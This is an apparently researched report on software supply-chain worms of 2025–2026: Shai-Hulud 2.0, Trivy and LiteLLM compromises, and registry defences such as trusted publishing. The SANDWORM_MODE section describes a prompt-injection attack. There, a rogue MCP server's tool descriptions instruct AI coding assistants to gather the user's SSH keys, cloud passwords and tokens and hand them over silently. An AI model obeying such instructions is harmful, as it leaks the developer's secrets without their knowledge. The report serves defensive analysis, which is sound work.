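### GlassWorm, October 2025

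GlassWorm, the next malware to be called a worm, probably wasn't one. It spread through extensions, which are add-ons for code editors, on Open VSX, a public registry that supplies AI code editors such as Cursor. Koi Security, which reported GlassWorm on 18 October 2025, initially found it in seven extensions with about 35,800 downloads in total. The attackers hid malicious code in invisible Unicode characters, so a person reading the file saw only what looked like empty space. Editors usually update extensions automatically, so existing users could receive the malware without doing anything.

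GlassWorm stole npm, GitHub and Open VSX credentials, targeted cryptocurrency wallets, and took its instructions from the Solana blockchain. Koi called it self-propagating because the attackers could use the stolen credentials to infect more extensions and packages. But later that month the Eclipse Foundation, which runs Open VSX, said that GlassWorm had not spread autonomously, and that the attackers had used publishing tokens that developers had accidentally exposed. It also thought that bots had inflated the download count.

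Researchers found code in Shai-Hulud for each step of self-replication, from testing a stolen token to publishing infected packages. The public evidence shows that GlassWorm stole credentials, but not that it published infected extensions automatically. It also moved slowly, with only three more infected extensions coming to light in early November, though a worm that found few usable tokens would also be slow. Although GlassWorm had collected most of what a worm would need, it is better classed as an operator-run campaign, because the Eclipse Foundation's account explains how the extensions became infected without self-replication.

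### Shai-Hulud 2.0, November 2025

On 24 November 2025, a second npm worm infected about four times as many packages as the first. Datadog Security Labs' *The Shai-Hulud 2.0 npm worm* (2025) counts 1,092 infected versions of 796 packages, which together had more than 20 million weekly downloads. These figures are less ambiguous than September's because Datadog combined lists from seven security companies, removed the duplicates, and counted packages and versions separately. The last new infection Datadog saw was published at 18:00 UTC that day.

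The worm probably had several starting points. Datadog, citing the security researcher Charlie Eriksen, traces the earliest infections to a malicious change in a repository of the open-source project AsyncAPI. That repository's build workflows may have had weaknesses similar to the one in Nx. PostHog, a data-analysis company whose packages the worm also infected, later reported that an attacker had stolen its npm token through a malicious change to its code.

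Version 2.0 used a pre-install script instead of the original Shai-Hulud's post-install script, a change also noted by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. npm runs a pre-install script before it installs the package, so the worm could do its work even if the installation then failed. The script first installed Bun, a program for running JavaScript, and used it to run the main part of the worm. Datadog thought this was meant to avoid security tools that monitor Node.js, the program npm normally uses.

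Later versions of the September worm had looked for secrets stored with Amazon's and Google's cloud services. Version 2.0 also looked for those stored with Microsoft's, and it could take temporary credentials from more kinds of cloud machine. It would infect up to 100 packages per account, five times the previous limit. GitHub's *Strengthening supply chain security* (2025) reports that the worm also behaved differently on build systems and tried to gain extra privileges on some of them.

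Any of these changes could help explain why the November outbreak was larger, as could the popularity of the first packages infected. The published figures aren't enough to separate these causes. In those figures, the November worm infected an average of 1.4 versions per package, compared with 2.7 on Socket's list in September.

Version 2.0 could also give the attackers remote control of a victim's computer. GitHub lets people use their own computers as build runners, and the worm registered the infected computer as one. It also created a deliberately insecure workflow that let the attackers run commands on the computer by posting a message in a GitHub discussion. This traffic goes through GitHub and looks fairly normal. When Datadog published its analysis, it believed the attackers had not yet used this channel.

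### One victim's credentials, another victim's secrets

Like the first worm, Shai-Hulud 2.0 saved stolen data in public repositories under the victim's GitHub account. When a victim didn't have the GitHub token this required, the worm searched GitHub for repositories that other copies of it had created, took a stolen token from one of them, and checked whether it still worked. If it did, the worm uploaded the new victim's data to the earlier victim's account.

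Suppose Ana has a GitHub token on her laptop and Ben, a stranger to her, does not. The worm infects Ana first and puts her token in a public repository. A copy on Ben's machine later finds the token and uses it to publish his cloud passwords under Ana's account. Ben could search his own GitHub account and find nothing wrong, because the passwords are in Ana's.

Borrowing GitHub tokens made the worm harder to disrupt. In September, CISA had advised companies to block connections to the outside service that received stolen data, but blocking GitHub is much less practical for a software company. Every copy of the worm could also find tokens that other copies had published, so it didn't need a central server to share them. Borrowed GitHub tokens did not directly help the worm infect npm packages, though, because in the code that Datadog reconstructed, publishing still required an npm token from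 the victim's own machine.

The borrowing also makes victims hard to count. Datadog found over 500 GitHub users with the worm's repositories, belonging to more than 150 organisations, and called this a lower bound. Those users had over 14,000 such repositories, or about 28 each. Some probably came from build runners that repeatedly installed infected packages, and others from victims like Ben.

GitGuardian later examined the secrets and found 33,185 distinct ones, of which 3,760 still worked when it checked them, SC Media reported. That is about 11%, compared with roughly half after the Nx attack. Owners may have become quicker at replacing stolen credentials, but the share also depends on how soon GitGuardian ran its checks. Most infected machines held ten secrets or fewer, while about 5% held more than 100.

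GitHub described the September and November worms as a single campaign by an organised adversary who studied defences and adapted to them. The worms' similar methods and shared theme fit this view but don't prove it, because anyone could have copied the first worm's code from hundreds of public releases. GitHub also warned that attackers could hold some stolen tokens and use them weeks or months later. Attackers had already done this once, if Wiz was right about the origin of Shai-Hulud.

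### Did the worm wipe anyone's files?

Shai-Hulud 2.0 contained code to destroy the files in a victim's home directory, the folder that usually holds a person's documents and settings. According to Datadog Security Labs, the worm would run this code only if it had no working GitHub token, could not get one from another victim, and had no npm token. Without those tokens, it could neither upload stolen data nor spread.

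At the height of the outbreak, these conditions were probably rare, because the worm could search thousands of public repositories for a token. They would have become more common as GitHub deleted the repositories and revoked the tokens. A company that blocked its build machines from reaching GitHub might also have made a wipe more likely, at least on machines with no npm token. GitHub still had good reason to revoke the tokens, since each one gave strangers access to somebody's code.

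Neither Datadog nor GitHub describes a victim who lost files this way. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* also treats the wipe as conditional, and says that Datadog's analysis does not show that every infection ran it. Reports that Shai-Hulud 2.0 "wiped home directories" therefore describe a capability that no one is known to have seen used.

Some wipes may still have happened. Researchers measured the outbreak mainly by counting the repositories that the worm created, and it would not have created one from a machine where it ran the destructive code. Victims would have had to report the wipe themselves, and they might not have known that an npm package was to blame.

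## The first registry response: replacing long-lived publishing tokens

Both Shai-Hulud worms needed a working npm token from the victim's machine to publish anything, and GitHub built its response around that fact. In September 2025, after the first outbreak, GitHub announced that npm would soon accept only three ways of publishing: from a maintainer's own computer with two-factor authentication, with a token that expired within seven days, or through trusted publishing. npm had offered trusted publishing for less than two months, and GitHub had planned to let projects adopt it at their own pace. Now it urged every project to switch as soon as possible.

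npm had two kinds of token. A classic token gave broad access to its owner's whole account. A granular token could cover only chosen packages and carry an expiry date. GitHub planned to abolish classic tokens and shorten the life of granular ones. It also wanted maintainers who used one-time codes as their second factor to move to passkeys, because a fake website can trick someone into typing a code but can't use a passkey that belongs to the real site.

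Some of this was overdue. Saccone had asked npm for expiring login tokens and two-factor publishing in January 2016.

### From seven days to 90

GitHub relaxed the seven-day limit before it took effect. GitHub's *Strengthening npm security* (2025), published on 29 September, set a default life of seven days for new publishing tokens and a maximum of 90 days. Previously, the default had been 30 days, with no maximum. The new rules began on 13 October, according to heise's *After major attack*. GitHub first said that existing tokens would keep their expiry dates, but its *npm security update* (2025) brought any expiry date after 3 February 2026 forward to that day.

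Some maintainers doubted that expiry dates would help. In *Package Maintainers Call for Improvements to GitHub's New npm Security Plan*, Gooding (2025) reports that Jordan Harband questioned whether they would have prevented any real attack, since most attacks involved rogue maintainers or freshly stolen tokens. His point is fair for a worm that publishes within seconds of finding a token, but thieves also save tokens for later. If Wiz was right that Shai-Hulud began with tokens from the Nx attack, about 19 days passed between the theft and the first infection. A seven-day token would have expired by then. A 90-day token stolen at a random point in its life would have had about a 79% chance of still working, unless somebody had revoked it.

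Another maintainer, Eric Cornelissen, warned that a shorter limit would lead developers to give each token access to too many packages, because that was easier than repeatedly setting up a separate token for each package. A thief would then have less time to use a stolen token but could infect more packages with it.

GitHub also removed classic tokens later than planned, on 9 December 2025 instead of 19 November, according to its *npm classic tokens revoked, session-based auth and CLI token management now available* (2025). Shai-Hulud 2.0 struck between those dates, on 24 November. Removing classic tokens on time might have made that outbreak smaller, but it is unclear how many of the worm's tokens were classic, and the worm could also have used granular tokens.

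In the December release, GitHub also replaced the long-lived tokens that npm logins left on developers' machines with two-hour sessions. npm now asks for the second factor when a developer publishes. GitHub also made two-factor authentication the default for new packages, but did not change the settings of existing ones.

The move to passkeys is incomplete. In October 2025, npm stopped letting users set up one-time codes, but *Two factor authentication across package registries* (August 2026) still lists the codes among npm's accepted methods.

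### Tokens that skip the second factor

A build runner can't tap a security key, so in November 2025 GitHub added an option that lets a granular token publish without the second factor. The option is off by default, but projects that publish automatically with a token need it. Anyone who steals a token with this option turned on can publish malicious releases without the maintainer's approval while the token is valid.

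A thief could also have kept access after a token's 90-day limit. Until the end of July 2026, a thief could use one of these tokens to create more tokens or add a new maintainer to a package, according to GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026). npm now requires the second factor for those actions.

In September 2025, the maintainer Wesley Todd welcomed the stricter defaults but said that the plan still lacked a way to require a second factor for automated releases. In its December post, GitHub promised to address this with staged publishing, which holds a release until a maintainer approves it. GitHub released the feature in May 2026.

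Starting in January 2027, GitHub plans to block tokens that skip the second factor from publishing directly. For projects that can't yet use trusted publishing, GitHub's *Stage-only npm tokens for safer automation* (2026) introduces a replacement token that can submit a release for approval and make some other changes to a package, but can't publish directly. As of December 2026, the older tokens can still publish, more than a year after GitHub first proposed to restrict them.

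### The credential exchange in trusted publishing

Trusted publishing uses OpenID Connect, a standard that lets one online service prove to another who is asking for access. Suppose a team publishes a Python library from GitHub with a workflow called release.yml. A maintainer first registers the repository and the workflow's filename with PyPI. PyPI also looks up and stores the permanent ID number of the GitHub account that owns the repository, according to PyPI's *Internals and Technical Details*. Otherwise, someone could claim an abandoned account name, recreate the repository and publish as the old team.

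When the team makes a release, the workflow requests an identity token from GitHub. This token is a signed statement that names the repository, its owner, the workflow, the service that should receive it, and the time it expires. A different workflow in the same repository can't get a token that names release.yml. Strangers who propose changes to the code generally can't get one either, unless the workflow uses a type of trigger that PyPI's *Security model and considerations* calls fundamentally dangerous.

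The workflow sends the identity token to PyPI, which checks GitHub's signature, the intended recipient and the expiry time. PyPI then compares the token's other details with its registered publishers. Larson, who wrote a specification of the method for package registries, also recommends rejecting reused tokens if the build provider gives each token a unique number.

If everything matches, PyPI issues its own upload token, which lasts 15 minutes, and the workflow uses it to upload the release. PyPI could have accepted GitHub's identity token directly, but PyPI's tokens start with a recognisable prefix, so GitHub can spot them in public code and report them to PyPI, which revokes them. Identity tokens look mostly like random text and are much harder to find.

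The upload token covers every project that registered the same workflow. This suits teams that release several related packages together, but an attacker who steals one token may be able to infect all of them.

### Where the worm gets stuck

Shai-Hulud searched a machine for an npm token, tested it, looked up the packages the token could publish and infected them. If every package a developer maintains uses trusted publishing and the old tokens are gone, the worm finds no npm token it can use to spread further.

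After a maintainer sets up trusted publishing, npm still accepts the old tokens unless the maintainer also chooses a setting that disallows them, as npm recommends. Santos-Grueiro tested such a setting against the 41 malicious releases in the study of stolen credentials. It would have blocked all 20 that attackers published with a stolen token alone, but none of the 21 that came from hijacked accounts, because someone who controls an account can change its settings.

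To remedy this, Samuel Attard, a maintainer of Electron, a tool for building desktop apps, proposed that once a package had used trusted publishing, only npm's support staff should be able to turn it off, and only in extreme cases. npm has not gone that far, although changing the settings now requires the second factor.

In *Publishing More Securely on npm*, written shortly before the December changes, the OpenJS Foundation advised maintainers of critical packages not to adopt trusted publishing yet. The foundation, which supports many widely used JavaScript projects, said trusted publishing as it then stood would not prevent attacks such as Shai-Hulud. That was true for packages that still accepted tokens, but too pessimistic for those that had disallowed them, because the 2025 worms published with npm tokens. The foundation recommended that small teams publish critical packages by hand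 with two-factor authentication, then log out and delete the login token.

### Trusting the build runner

Trusted publishing is secure only if the publishing job runs only code the project trusts. The registry can check which workflow requested a credential, but not whether malicious code inside that workflow made the request. PyPI's security guide therefore warns that a weakness in the workflow can be as serious as a stolen credential.

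The guide recommends building the package in one job and publishing it in another that only fetches and uploads the finished files. A malicious dependency that runs during the build then has no access to the identity token. The sample GitHub Actions workflow in npm's documentation is riskier. It installs dependencies, builds the package, runs the tests and publishes in one job that has permission to request an identity token, so a malicious package that ran during the tests could request one too.

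An attacker may also change the publishing workflow. By default, anyone who can add code to a repository without approval can alter this workflow, so a stolen GitHub token may be enough to publish a package. Both Shai-Hulud worms stole such tokens. Projects can guard against this by requiring a person to approve each run of the publishing job. Optimism found that with trusted publishing, npm tokens could no longer be stolen from its build system, but it listed altered workflows and malicious code merged into a release branch among the remaining risks.

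GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025) said that nobody could steal or reuse trusted publishing credentials, while PyPI told maintainers to protect them from theft. The worm of May 2026 showed that PyPI's advice was better. By late September 2026, Santos-Grueiro had counted 119 malicious versions of 46 npm packages that attackers had published through the projects' own trusted publishers.

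### The cost of switching and the choice of build provider

Moving to trusted publishing was slow for people with many packages because, at first, they had to configure each one separately. Attard said that Electron had more than 50 to migrate, and the OpenJS Foundation noted that many maintainers looked after hundreds. GitHub addressed the problem in February 2026 with a command that configures many packages at once, described in *npm bulk trusted publishing config and script security now generally available* (2026).

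Other gaps gave maintainers a reason to keep their old tokens. Each package could have only one registered workflow, so a project that used separate workflows for stable and test releases often kept a token for one of them. GitHub removed that limit in September (*Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm*, 2026). Even projects that had otherwise given up tokens still needed one to change the labels that mark the latest version, until GitHub let workflows do this later that month (*Opt-in dist-tag permissions for npm trusted publishing*, 2026).

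The limited choice of build providers was harder to fix. npm initially supported only GitHub Actions and GitLab's hosted service, which left out companies that used other providers or ran their own build machines. This requirement could push projects towards GitHub's own service, but the short list also has a technical reason. Larson explains that each provider puts different details in its identity tokens, so a registry has to write separate checks for each provider and update them when those details change.

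GitHub added a third provider, CircleCI, in April 2026. GitHub's *npm trusted publishing now supports CircleCI* (2026) said that a large majority of publishers used a build provider that npm's system now covered. This counts publishers who could switch, whether or not they had. npm's documentation still lists only three providers and excludes companies' own build machines. Shai-Hulud 2.0 registered infected laptops as build runners, and the exclusion should at least stop a worm from publishing through them.

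PyPI accepts more services, including Google Cloud and the build company ActiveState. In November 2025 it began testing support for companies that run their own copies of GitLab. PyPI's staff had to set up each company by hand, according to PyPI's *Trusted Publishing is popular, now for GitLab Self-Managed and Organizations* (2025).

### Adoption across registries

The table combines the launch dates in GitHub's September 2025 plan with the rules that *Two factor authentication across package registries* found in August 2026.

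| Registry | Language or platform | Trusted publishing since | Who must use a second factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyPI | Python | April 2023 | Every account holder |
| RubyGems | Ruby | December 2023 | Owners of packages with over 180 million downloads |
| npm | JavaScript | July 2025 | Anyone publishing without a token that skips it |
| crates.io | Rust | July 2025 | No rule of its own; depends on the user's GitHub account |
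| NuGet | .NET | September 2025 | Every account holder |

Other services have been slower to adopt trusted publishing. Microsoft recently launched it for add-ons to its Visual Studio programming tools, as Kristensen (2026) describes in *Moving Visual Studio Extension Publishing to OIDC*. Swift's package manager still supports only long-lived credentials for registries. On 30 November, *Trusted Publishing in SwiftPM* (Braden, 2026) proposed adding trusted publishing.

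Most files uploaded to PyPI in October 2025 still didn't use trusted publishing, though its share had risen from about 10% in February 2024 to just over 25%. Total uploads grew so much over that period that the number of files uploaded by other methods also rose, from about 217,000 a month to around 280,000. PyPI (2025) reported that more than 50,000 projects were using trusted publishing by the end of 2025.

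Santos-Grueiro found signed provenance on 51% of the popular npm packages sampled and 26% of the randomly chosen ones. These figures probably overstate the use of trusted publishing, because builds that publish with tokens can also attach provenance, and the samples included only packages with regular releases.

Projects that switch to trusted publishing seem to stick with it. Of the 26 Rust packages with a trusted publisher in Santos-Grueiro's sample, 18 had blocked token uploads altogether. After the switch, only 3 of the 26 packages' 519 releases were published with a token. Persuading projects to switch before an attack is harder. LiteLLM, for example, adopted attestations for its PyPI releases only after attackers uploaded malicious versions in March 2026.

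## Worms reach AI coding tools and AI libraries, February to April 2026

On 20 February 2026, ten weeks after GitHub removed npm's classic tokens, Socket disclosed a new npm worm called SANDWORM_MODE. Like Shai-Hulud, it used stolen tokens to publish infected packages, but it also targeted AI coding tools. A month later, a group called TeamPCP broke into the security scanner Trivy. Within eight days, the group had used stolen credentials to attack npm, the AI library LiteLLM and several other projects.

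### SANDWORM_MODE

The worm started in 19 typosquatting packages published by two npm accounts. Some imitated AI coding tools such as Claude Code and OpenClaw, and others ordinary utilities, according to Help Net Security's *Self-spreading npm malware targets developers in new supply chain attack* (2026). The fakes behaved like the packages they imitated, so a developer who mistyped a name had little reason to notice the mistake.

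The malware worked in two stages. When a program loaded the package, the first stage took npm and GitHub tokens, environment variables and the keys to cryptocurrency wallets. It sent the wallet keys to the attackers within seconds. The second stage, which spread the malware, waited 48 to 96 hours on a developer's computer but started at once on a build runner, which may exist only briefly. In *SANDWORM_MODE*, Raj (2026) suggests that the delay was meant to outlast the automated tests that security companies run on new packages, which typically take no more than two minutes.

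With an npm token, the second stage looked up the victim's packages and published infected versions, starting with the most downloaded. With a GitHub token, it added a malicious package to the dependency lists in the victim's repositories, much as CERT/CC had described in 2016. It also changed the settings of Git, the program developers use to track changes to code. Every repository the developer later created or copied would then contain a script that put the malicious dependency back.

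SANDWORM_MODE could therefore spread by itself, but there is little sign that it did. The published analyses identify no confirmed victims. Five months later, *Denying the Worm* (2026), by the security company CrowdStrike, called it a proof of concept for a new class of attack. Typosquatting is a poor way to start an outbreak because few people install the fake packages. Raj's company, Endor Labs, also flagged the packages within two to five minutes of publication. npm then deleted them, while GitHub and the network company Cloudflare shut down the accounts and services that the attackers were using.

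SC Media's *SANDWORM_MODE* reports that Socket thought the attackers were still testing the worm. They had switched off a function that would rewrite the worm's code using a language model on the victim's computer. In the samples that Raj examined, they had also switched off the code for destroying the victim's files. A related GitHub tool from the same attackers still contained comments explaining what its malicious code was for. Socket couldn't tell whether the new worm came from the makers of Shai-Hulud or an imitator. The *Dune* references in the worm's code fit either explanation.

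### A rogue tool for coding assistants

The second stage also tried to get the victim's AI assistant to collect secrets. It saved a small MCP server in a hidden folder, then looked for the settings files of Claude Code, Claude Desktop, Cursor, Continue and Windsurf and added the server to each assistant's list of tools.

The server offered three tools with ordinary-sounding purposes, such as checking code for mistakes. An AI assistant reads a tool's description to learn how to use it, and the attackers had hidden instructions in these descriptions, a technique called prompt injection. The instructions told the assistant to read the user's SSH keys, cloud passwords, npm tokens and settings files before using the tool, then pass their contents to the tool as background information without mentioning this to the user.

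Suppose a developer asks the assistant to check a project for mistakes, and the assistant picks the rogue tool. If it follows the instructions in the tool's description, it hands over the developer's cloud password along with the code, and the developer sees only the result of the check.

The secrets may never have left the victim's computer. Raj found that the server saved them to a file there, and he found no code that sent the file to the attackers. SC Media says the malware later sent these secrets out with the rest of the stolen data. Raj's finding is more specific because he looked for the code that would have done this, but another version of the malware could have contained it.

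It is also unclear how often assistants would have obeyed. Wiz measured refusals after the Nx attack, but the reports on SANDWORM_MODE give no such figures. An assistant might refuse the request or ask the user for permission before opening a private key.

The malware could already read most of these files on the victim's computer itself, so the assistant added little to what it could steal. But the rogue server could stay in the assistant's settings after the developer deleted the npm package. An assistant that opens files also attracts less suspicion than an unknown program. Socket therefore told affected developers to check their assistants' settings for MCP servers they didn't recognise.

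The malware took keys to AI services without using the assistant. It searched environment variables and settings files for keys to nine providers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Groq, Together, Fireworks, Replicate, Mistral and Cohere. It checked what it found against the recognisable pattern of each provider's keys. Anyone with such a key can run models at the owner's expense.

CrowdStrike found the worm hard to detect on a victim's machine because its activity looked like the ordinary work of coding assistants and build runners, which also run commands, edit settings and publish packages. Of the 14 behaviours that CrowdStrike investigated, nine produced a usable signal, and only two of those were reliable enough to trigger an alert to customers. The delay of two to four days before the worm became active made detection harder still, because a company might have deleted its record of the installation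 by then. Endor Labs had a much easier task, because it only had to notice that a new package with a misspelt name contained a large block of disguised code.

### Trivy and the secrets in its users' builds

Trivy, made by Aqua Security, checks software for known weaknesses. Many projects run it automatically on their build runners.

Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) dates the first break-in to late February. The attackers exploited a badly configured workflow and stole a token with broad access to Trivy's repositories. The Trivy team disclosed the theft on 1 March and replaced its credentials but missed some, so the attackers still had access.

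On 19 March they used it to release a malicious version of Trivy, 0.69.4, through the project's own release system. They also tampered with the two tools that run Trivy on GitHub Actions. A workflow usually specifies the version of such a tool with a tag, a label that anyone with enough access to the repository can move to different code. The attackers moved 76 of the 77 tags on one tool and all seven on the other, so workflows that had used the same version for years began running malicious code.

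The attackers disguised the change by copying the author, date and description of the code each tag had previously pointed to. The malware ran first and the real scan followed, so users saw the result they expected. Developers can avoid this trick by having their workflows refer to the code by its unique fingerprint instead of a tag, because changing the code changes the fingerprint.

On machines rented from GitHub, the malware read secrets from the memory of the program running the build. On companies' own machines, it searched more than 50 places where people keep passwords and keys. It encrypted what it stole so that only the attackers could read it. If it couldn't reach their server, it could put the encrypted file in a public repository under the victim's account. The encryption stopped strangers from reading the secrets, which they could do with Shai-Hulud's public repositories, but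 it also stops researchers from counting them the way GitGuardian did in 2025.

Aqua Security says it contained the attack in about three hours. But it tells users of one of the GitHub tools to treat any run in the almost 12 hours before 05:40 UTC on 20 March as suspect. On 22 March the attackers returned, published two more malicious versions of Trivy and made some of Aqua's internal repositories public. A victim who misses one credential may have to start the clean-up again.

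The malware stole secrets from Trivy's users automatically, but it didn't infect their projects. A person had to decide which of the stolen credentials to use next.

### CanisterWorm

About a day later, on the evening of 20 March, the attackers began publishing malicious versions of npm packages belonging to several companies. *TeamPCP deploys CanisterWorm on NPM following Trivy compromise* (Eriksen, 2026) lists 47 packages, including 28 from a publisher called EmilGroup. Aqua Security warned Trivy's users that attackers were using stolen npm tokens to spread malware, which supports the link between the two attacks.

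At first, CanisterWorm was not a true worm because it couldn't spread without the attackers. They ran a script that used the stolen npm tokens to infect every package each token could publish, including 28 EmilGroup packages in under a minute. Anyone who installed one of these packages on a Linux machine got a backdoor, a hidden program that lets attackers run more software later. But the malware didn't search that machine for npm tokens it could use to infect more packages.

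About an hour later, the attackers automated the missing step. New versions of the package @teale.io/eslint-config searched for npm tokens during installation and ran the publishing script with any they found. These versions contained a harmless test message instead of the backdoor, apparently because the attackers wanted to test the spreading first. They later released a version in which both the spreading and the backdoor worked.

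It is unclear how many packages the automatic version infected. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) attributes the whole npm outbreak to a self-propagating worm, but Eriksen's analysis of the code shows that someone had to run the script by hand to infect the first packages. Datadog's later list contains 66 npm packages. Of these, 45 belong to EmilGroup, 17 more than on Eriksen's list, and those 17 make up most of the growth between the two lists. A worm that was spreading well would have reached many new publishers. The attackers therefore probably did most of the damage themselves by running the script.

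npm's new token rules did not prevent the outbreak. Classic tokens no longer worked, so the attackers must have used granular ones, most likely with the option to skip the second factor. Expiry dates were little help, as Harband had warned, because the attackers used the tokens about a day after stealing them.

The name comes from the canister that gave the backdoor its instructions. A canister is a program stored on a blockchain called the Internet Computer. Infected machines asked the canister for a web address and downloaded whatever program they found there. According to Eriksen, quoted in The Hacker News (2026), this was the first publicly documented use of a canister for this purpose. Because a blockchain runs on many computers, defenders had no single server to shut down. However, the canister had become unavailable by the evening of 22 March because of a policy violation, according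 to Aqua Security.

For the first two days, the canister pointed to a music video as a joke. On 22 March it began supplying a script that targeted Kubernetes, software that manages programs across a cluster of machines. The script checked the time zone and language settings to see whether a system was Iranian. If it was, the script tried to delete everything on the cluster's machines and restart them. If not, it installed another backdoor. Datadog doesn't identify anyone who lost data this way.

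### LiteLLM, a gateway to many AI services

On 23 March the attackers tampered with GitHub tools and two code-editor extensions from the security company Checkmarx. The next day they reached LiteLLM.

LiteLLM can run as a gateway that forwards requests from a company's programs to OpenAI, Anthropic or another AI provider. The company can then manage its API keys in one place, but an attacker who takes over the gateway may get the keys for every provider the company uses.

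The library also had over 95 million downloads a month, according to *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*. Trend Micro notes that everything from basic scripts to advanced coding agents installs it as a dependency.

*Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), written by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, describes three mistakes that let the attackers in. LiteLLM's build process used Trivy without fixing its version, so it could pick up a malicious release. All the build steps shared one environment. That environment contained long-lived credentials for publishing LiteLLM, including the one for PyPI, which the malicious Trivy could read when it ran its scan.

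PyPI's incident report traces the attack to a token exposed through Trivy. This supports the later explanation rather than LiteLLM's first statement, which suggested that the attackers might have taken over a maintainer's PyPI account. Trusted publishing would have removed that token from the build, but LiteLLM couldn't simply have switched it on because it ran its builds on CircleCI, which PyPI doesn't list as a supported service. After the attack, LiteLLM began moving its publishing to GitHub Actions so that it could use trusted publishing.

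An expiry date would have been less reliable. If the attackers stole the token on 19 March, even a seven-day token would have had about a one-in-three chance of still working when they used it.

Once they had the credentials, the attackers uploaded the two malicious releases by hand. The malware could spread only within a victim's Kubernetes cluster, and only if it found a suitable credential there.

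According to PyPI's figures, the malicious releases were available for just over two and a half hours. PyPI received the first malware report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload and blocked downloads 1 hour and 12 minutes later. LiteLLM says the releases were available for about 40 minutes, but PyPI's figures are more convincing because it distributed the releases and recorded each stage of the response. The releases had more than 119,000 downloads before PyPI blocked them, so the earlier count of 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes covers only part of the exposure.

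After FutureSearch reported the malware publicly on LiteLLM's GitHub page, the attackers tried to slow the response. According to Integrity360, they flooded the discussion with automated comments and used compromised maintainer accounts to close it. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) noted at 13:03 UTC that someone had closed the report as "not planned". PyPI, which received 13 reports through its own system, blocked the package a few minutes later.

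PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installs were fetching the latest version automatically. It compared downloads during the attack, about 780 a minute, with an average of around 1,700 a minute over a normal week. That average may be too low a baseline, because the attack took place on a Tuesday, when developers are at work. Trend Micro reported 3.4 million downloads in a single day, or almost 2,400 a minute, which would put the share nearer a third.

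The malware may have collected fewer AI keys than one would expect from these numbers. LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made copy of the gateway, specifies the exact versions of its dependencies and did not include the malicious releases. LiteLLM's own cloud service was also safe. Companies that ran their gateways on either one, and so kept many keys in one place, avoided the attack unless they had also installed LiteLLM another way.

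Three days later, the attackers published two malicious versions of telnyx, a Python library for phone services. They hid part of the malware in an audio file. Reports from people PyPI trusts triggered an automatic block, but by then the versions had been available for 3 hours and 42 minutes, over an hour longer than the malicious LiteLLM versions.

| Date in 2026 | Step | How the attack moved on |
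|---|---|---|
| Late February | Theft of a Trivy token | Operator |
| 19 March | Malicious Trivy releases | Operator; theft from users was automatic |
| 20 March | First CanisterWorm packages | Operator, with a script that infected packages in bulk |
| 20 March, an hour later | New versions of CanisterWorm | Self-spreading |
| 23 March | Checkmarx tools and extensions | Operator |
| 24 March | LiteLLM | Operator; automatic only inside a victim's cluster |
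| 27 March | telnyx | Operator |

PyPI describes the campaign as a cycle in which each set of stolen credentials gives the attackers access to more packages. It spread like a worm, except that a person usually chose the next project. This made it slower than Shai-Hulud, but it let the attackers search the stolen credentials for valuable targets such as LiteLLM.

### Who TeamPCP are and what they want

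The attackers put the name TeamPCP in the malware they used against Trivy. Aqua Security says the group also goes by DeadCatx3, PCPcat and ShellForce, and that it was already known for breaking into badly configured cloud systems. These included Ray, which AI teams use to run large jobs across many machines. Researchers had linked the group to data theft, ransomware and cryptocurrency mining.

Aqua Security finds the claim plausible because the methods and tools closely matched the group's earlier work, though it acknowledges that the name in the malware could be a false trail. The evidence that the same people carried out the two PyPI attacks is stronger. According to Datadog, the LiteLLM and telnyx malware encrypted stolen data with the same public key. An imitator could have copied that key, but could not have read the stolen data without the matching private key.

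The group's main aim seems to have been money. It took cloud credentials, which it could use or sell, and searched for many kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. But some of its actions had no obvious financial benefit. It renamed 44 of Aqua Security's internal repositories to boast about the break-in, and it left a message for Eriksen in its code after he wrote about CanisterWorm. The script aimed at Iran suggests a political motive, or at least a willingness to cause damage for its own sake. This evidence doesn't identify the group's members.

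### Axios, a large attack without a worm

The attack on axios on 31 March, four days after the one on telnyx, was the work of a different actor and not part of the same campaign. The malware did not spread to other packages.

According to Voss, the malicious versions were 1.14.1 and 0.30.4. Publishing 0.30.4 as well exposed projects that still used the old 0.30 series and would not have installed 1.14.1 automatically. The malware also reached OpenAI's process for signing its apps.

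Axios had far more users than the packages that CanisterWorm infected, and the attacker needed only one maintainer's account to reach those users. But defenders also had only one package to clean up. A worm is more useful when the attacker has tokens for many small packages and no access to a large one.

### CanisterSprawl, from npm to PyPI

In April, a worm called CanisterSprawl spread from npm to PyPI. The 2025 worms had published only to npm, so they could not infect a Python package even if they had infected its maintainer's laptop. But a developer may publish JavaScript and Python packages from the same machine, and many AI companies offer their libraries in both languages. A worm that can use both npm and PyPI tokens can therefore spread between groups of users who share no packages.

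Anti-Abuse's *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worm Compromises npm Packages to Harvest Developer Tokens* describes a worm that used stolen npm tokens to spread. One infected package, @automagik/genie, had malicious versions numbered 4.260421.33 to 4.260421.40. The middle part of the number looks like a date, 21 April 2026. If so, the worm or its operators may have released as many as eight infected versions that day.

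A worm that crosses between registries is also harder to stop. npm can delete infected JavaScript packages and revoke npm tokens, but it has no control over PyPI. If PyPI acts more slowly, infected Python packages can keep stealing npm tokens and restart the npm outbreak. Limits on npm tokens don't help here either, because PyPI sets its own rules.

Socket and StepSecurity named the worm CanisterSprawl because it sent some of its stolen data to a canister, much as CanisterWorm had. The similarity is weak evidence that TeamPCP was responsible, because the group had left CanisterWorm's publishing script in readable form inside the infected packages, where anyone could study it. Unit 42 attributes two later waves, in May, to TeamPCP, but says that copycats have since made attribution harder. Those waves were part of Mini Shai-Hulud, a campaign that began on 29 April and soon published infected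 packages through projects' own trusted release systems.

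## May 2026: a worm published through trusted release pipelines

Mini Shai-Hulud began with the compromise of npm packages from the German software company SAP, which SAP's *Mini Shai Hulud npm Developer Package Supply Chain Attack* (2026) dates to 29 April 2026. In *Mini Shai-Hulud*, Raj and Plate (2026) found that four of the packages contained malware that stole credentials for GitHub, cloud services and AI coding tools. Like Shai-Hulud 2.0, the malware ran on Bun to avoid security tools that monitor Node.js.

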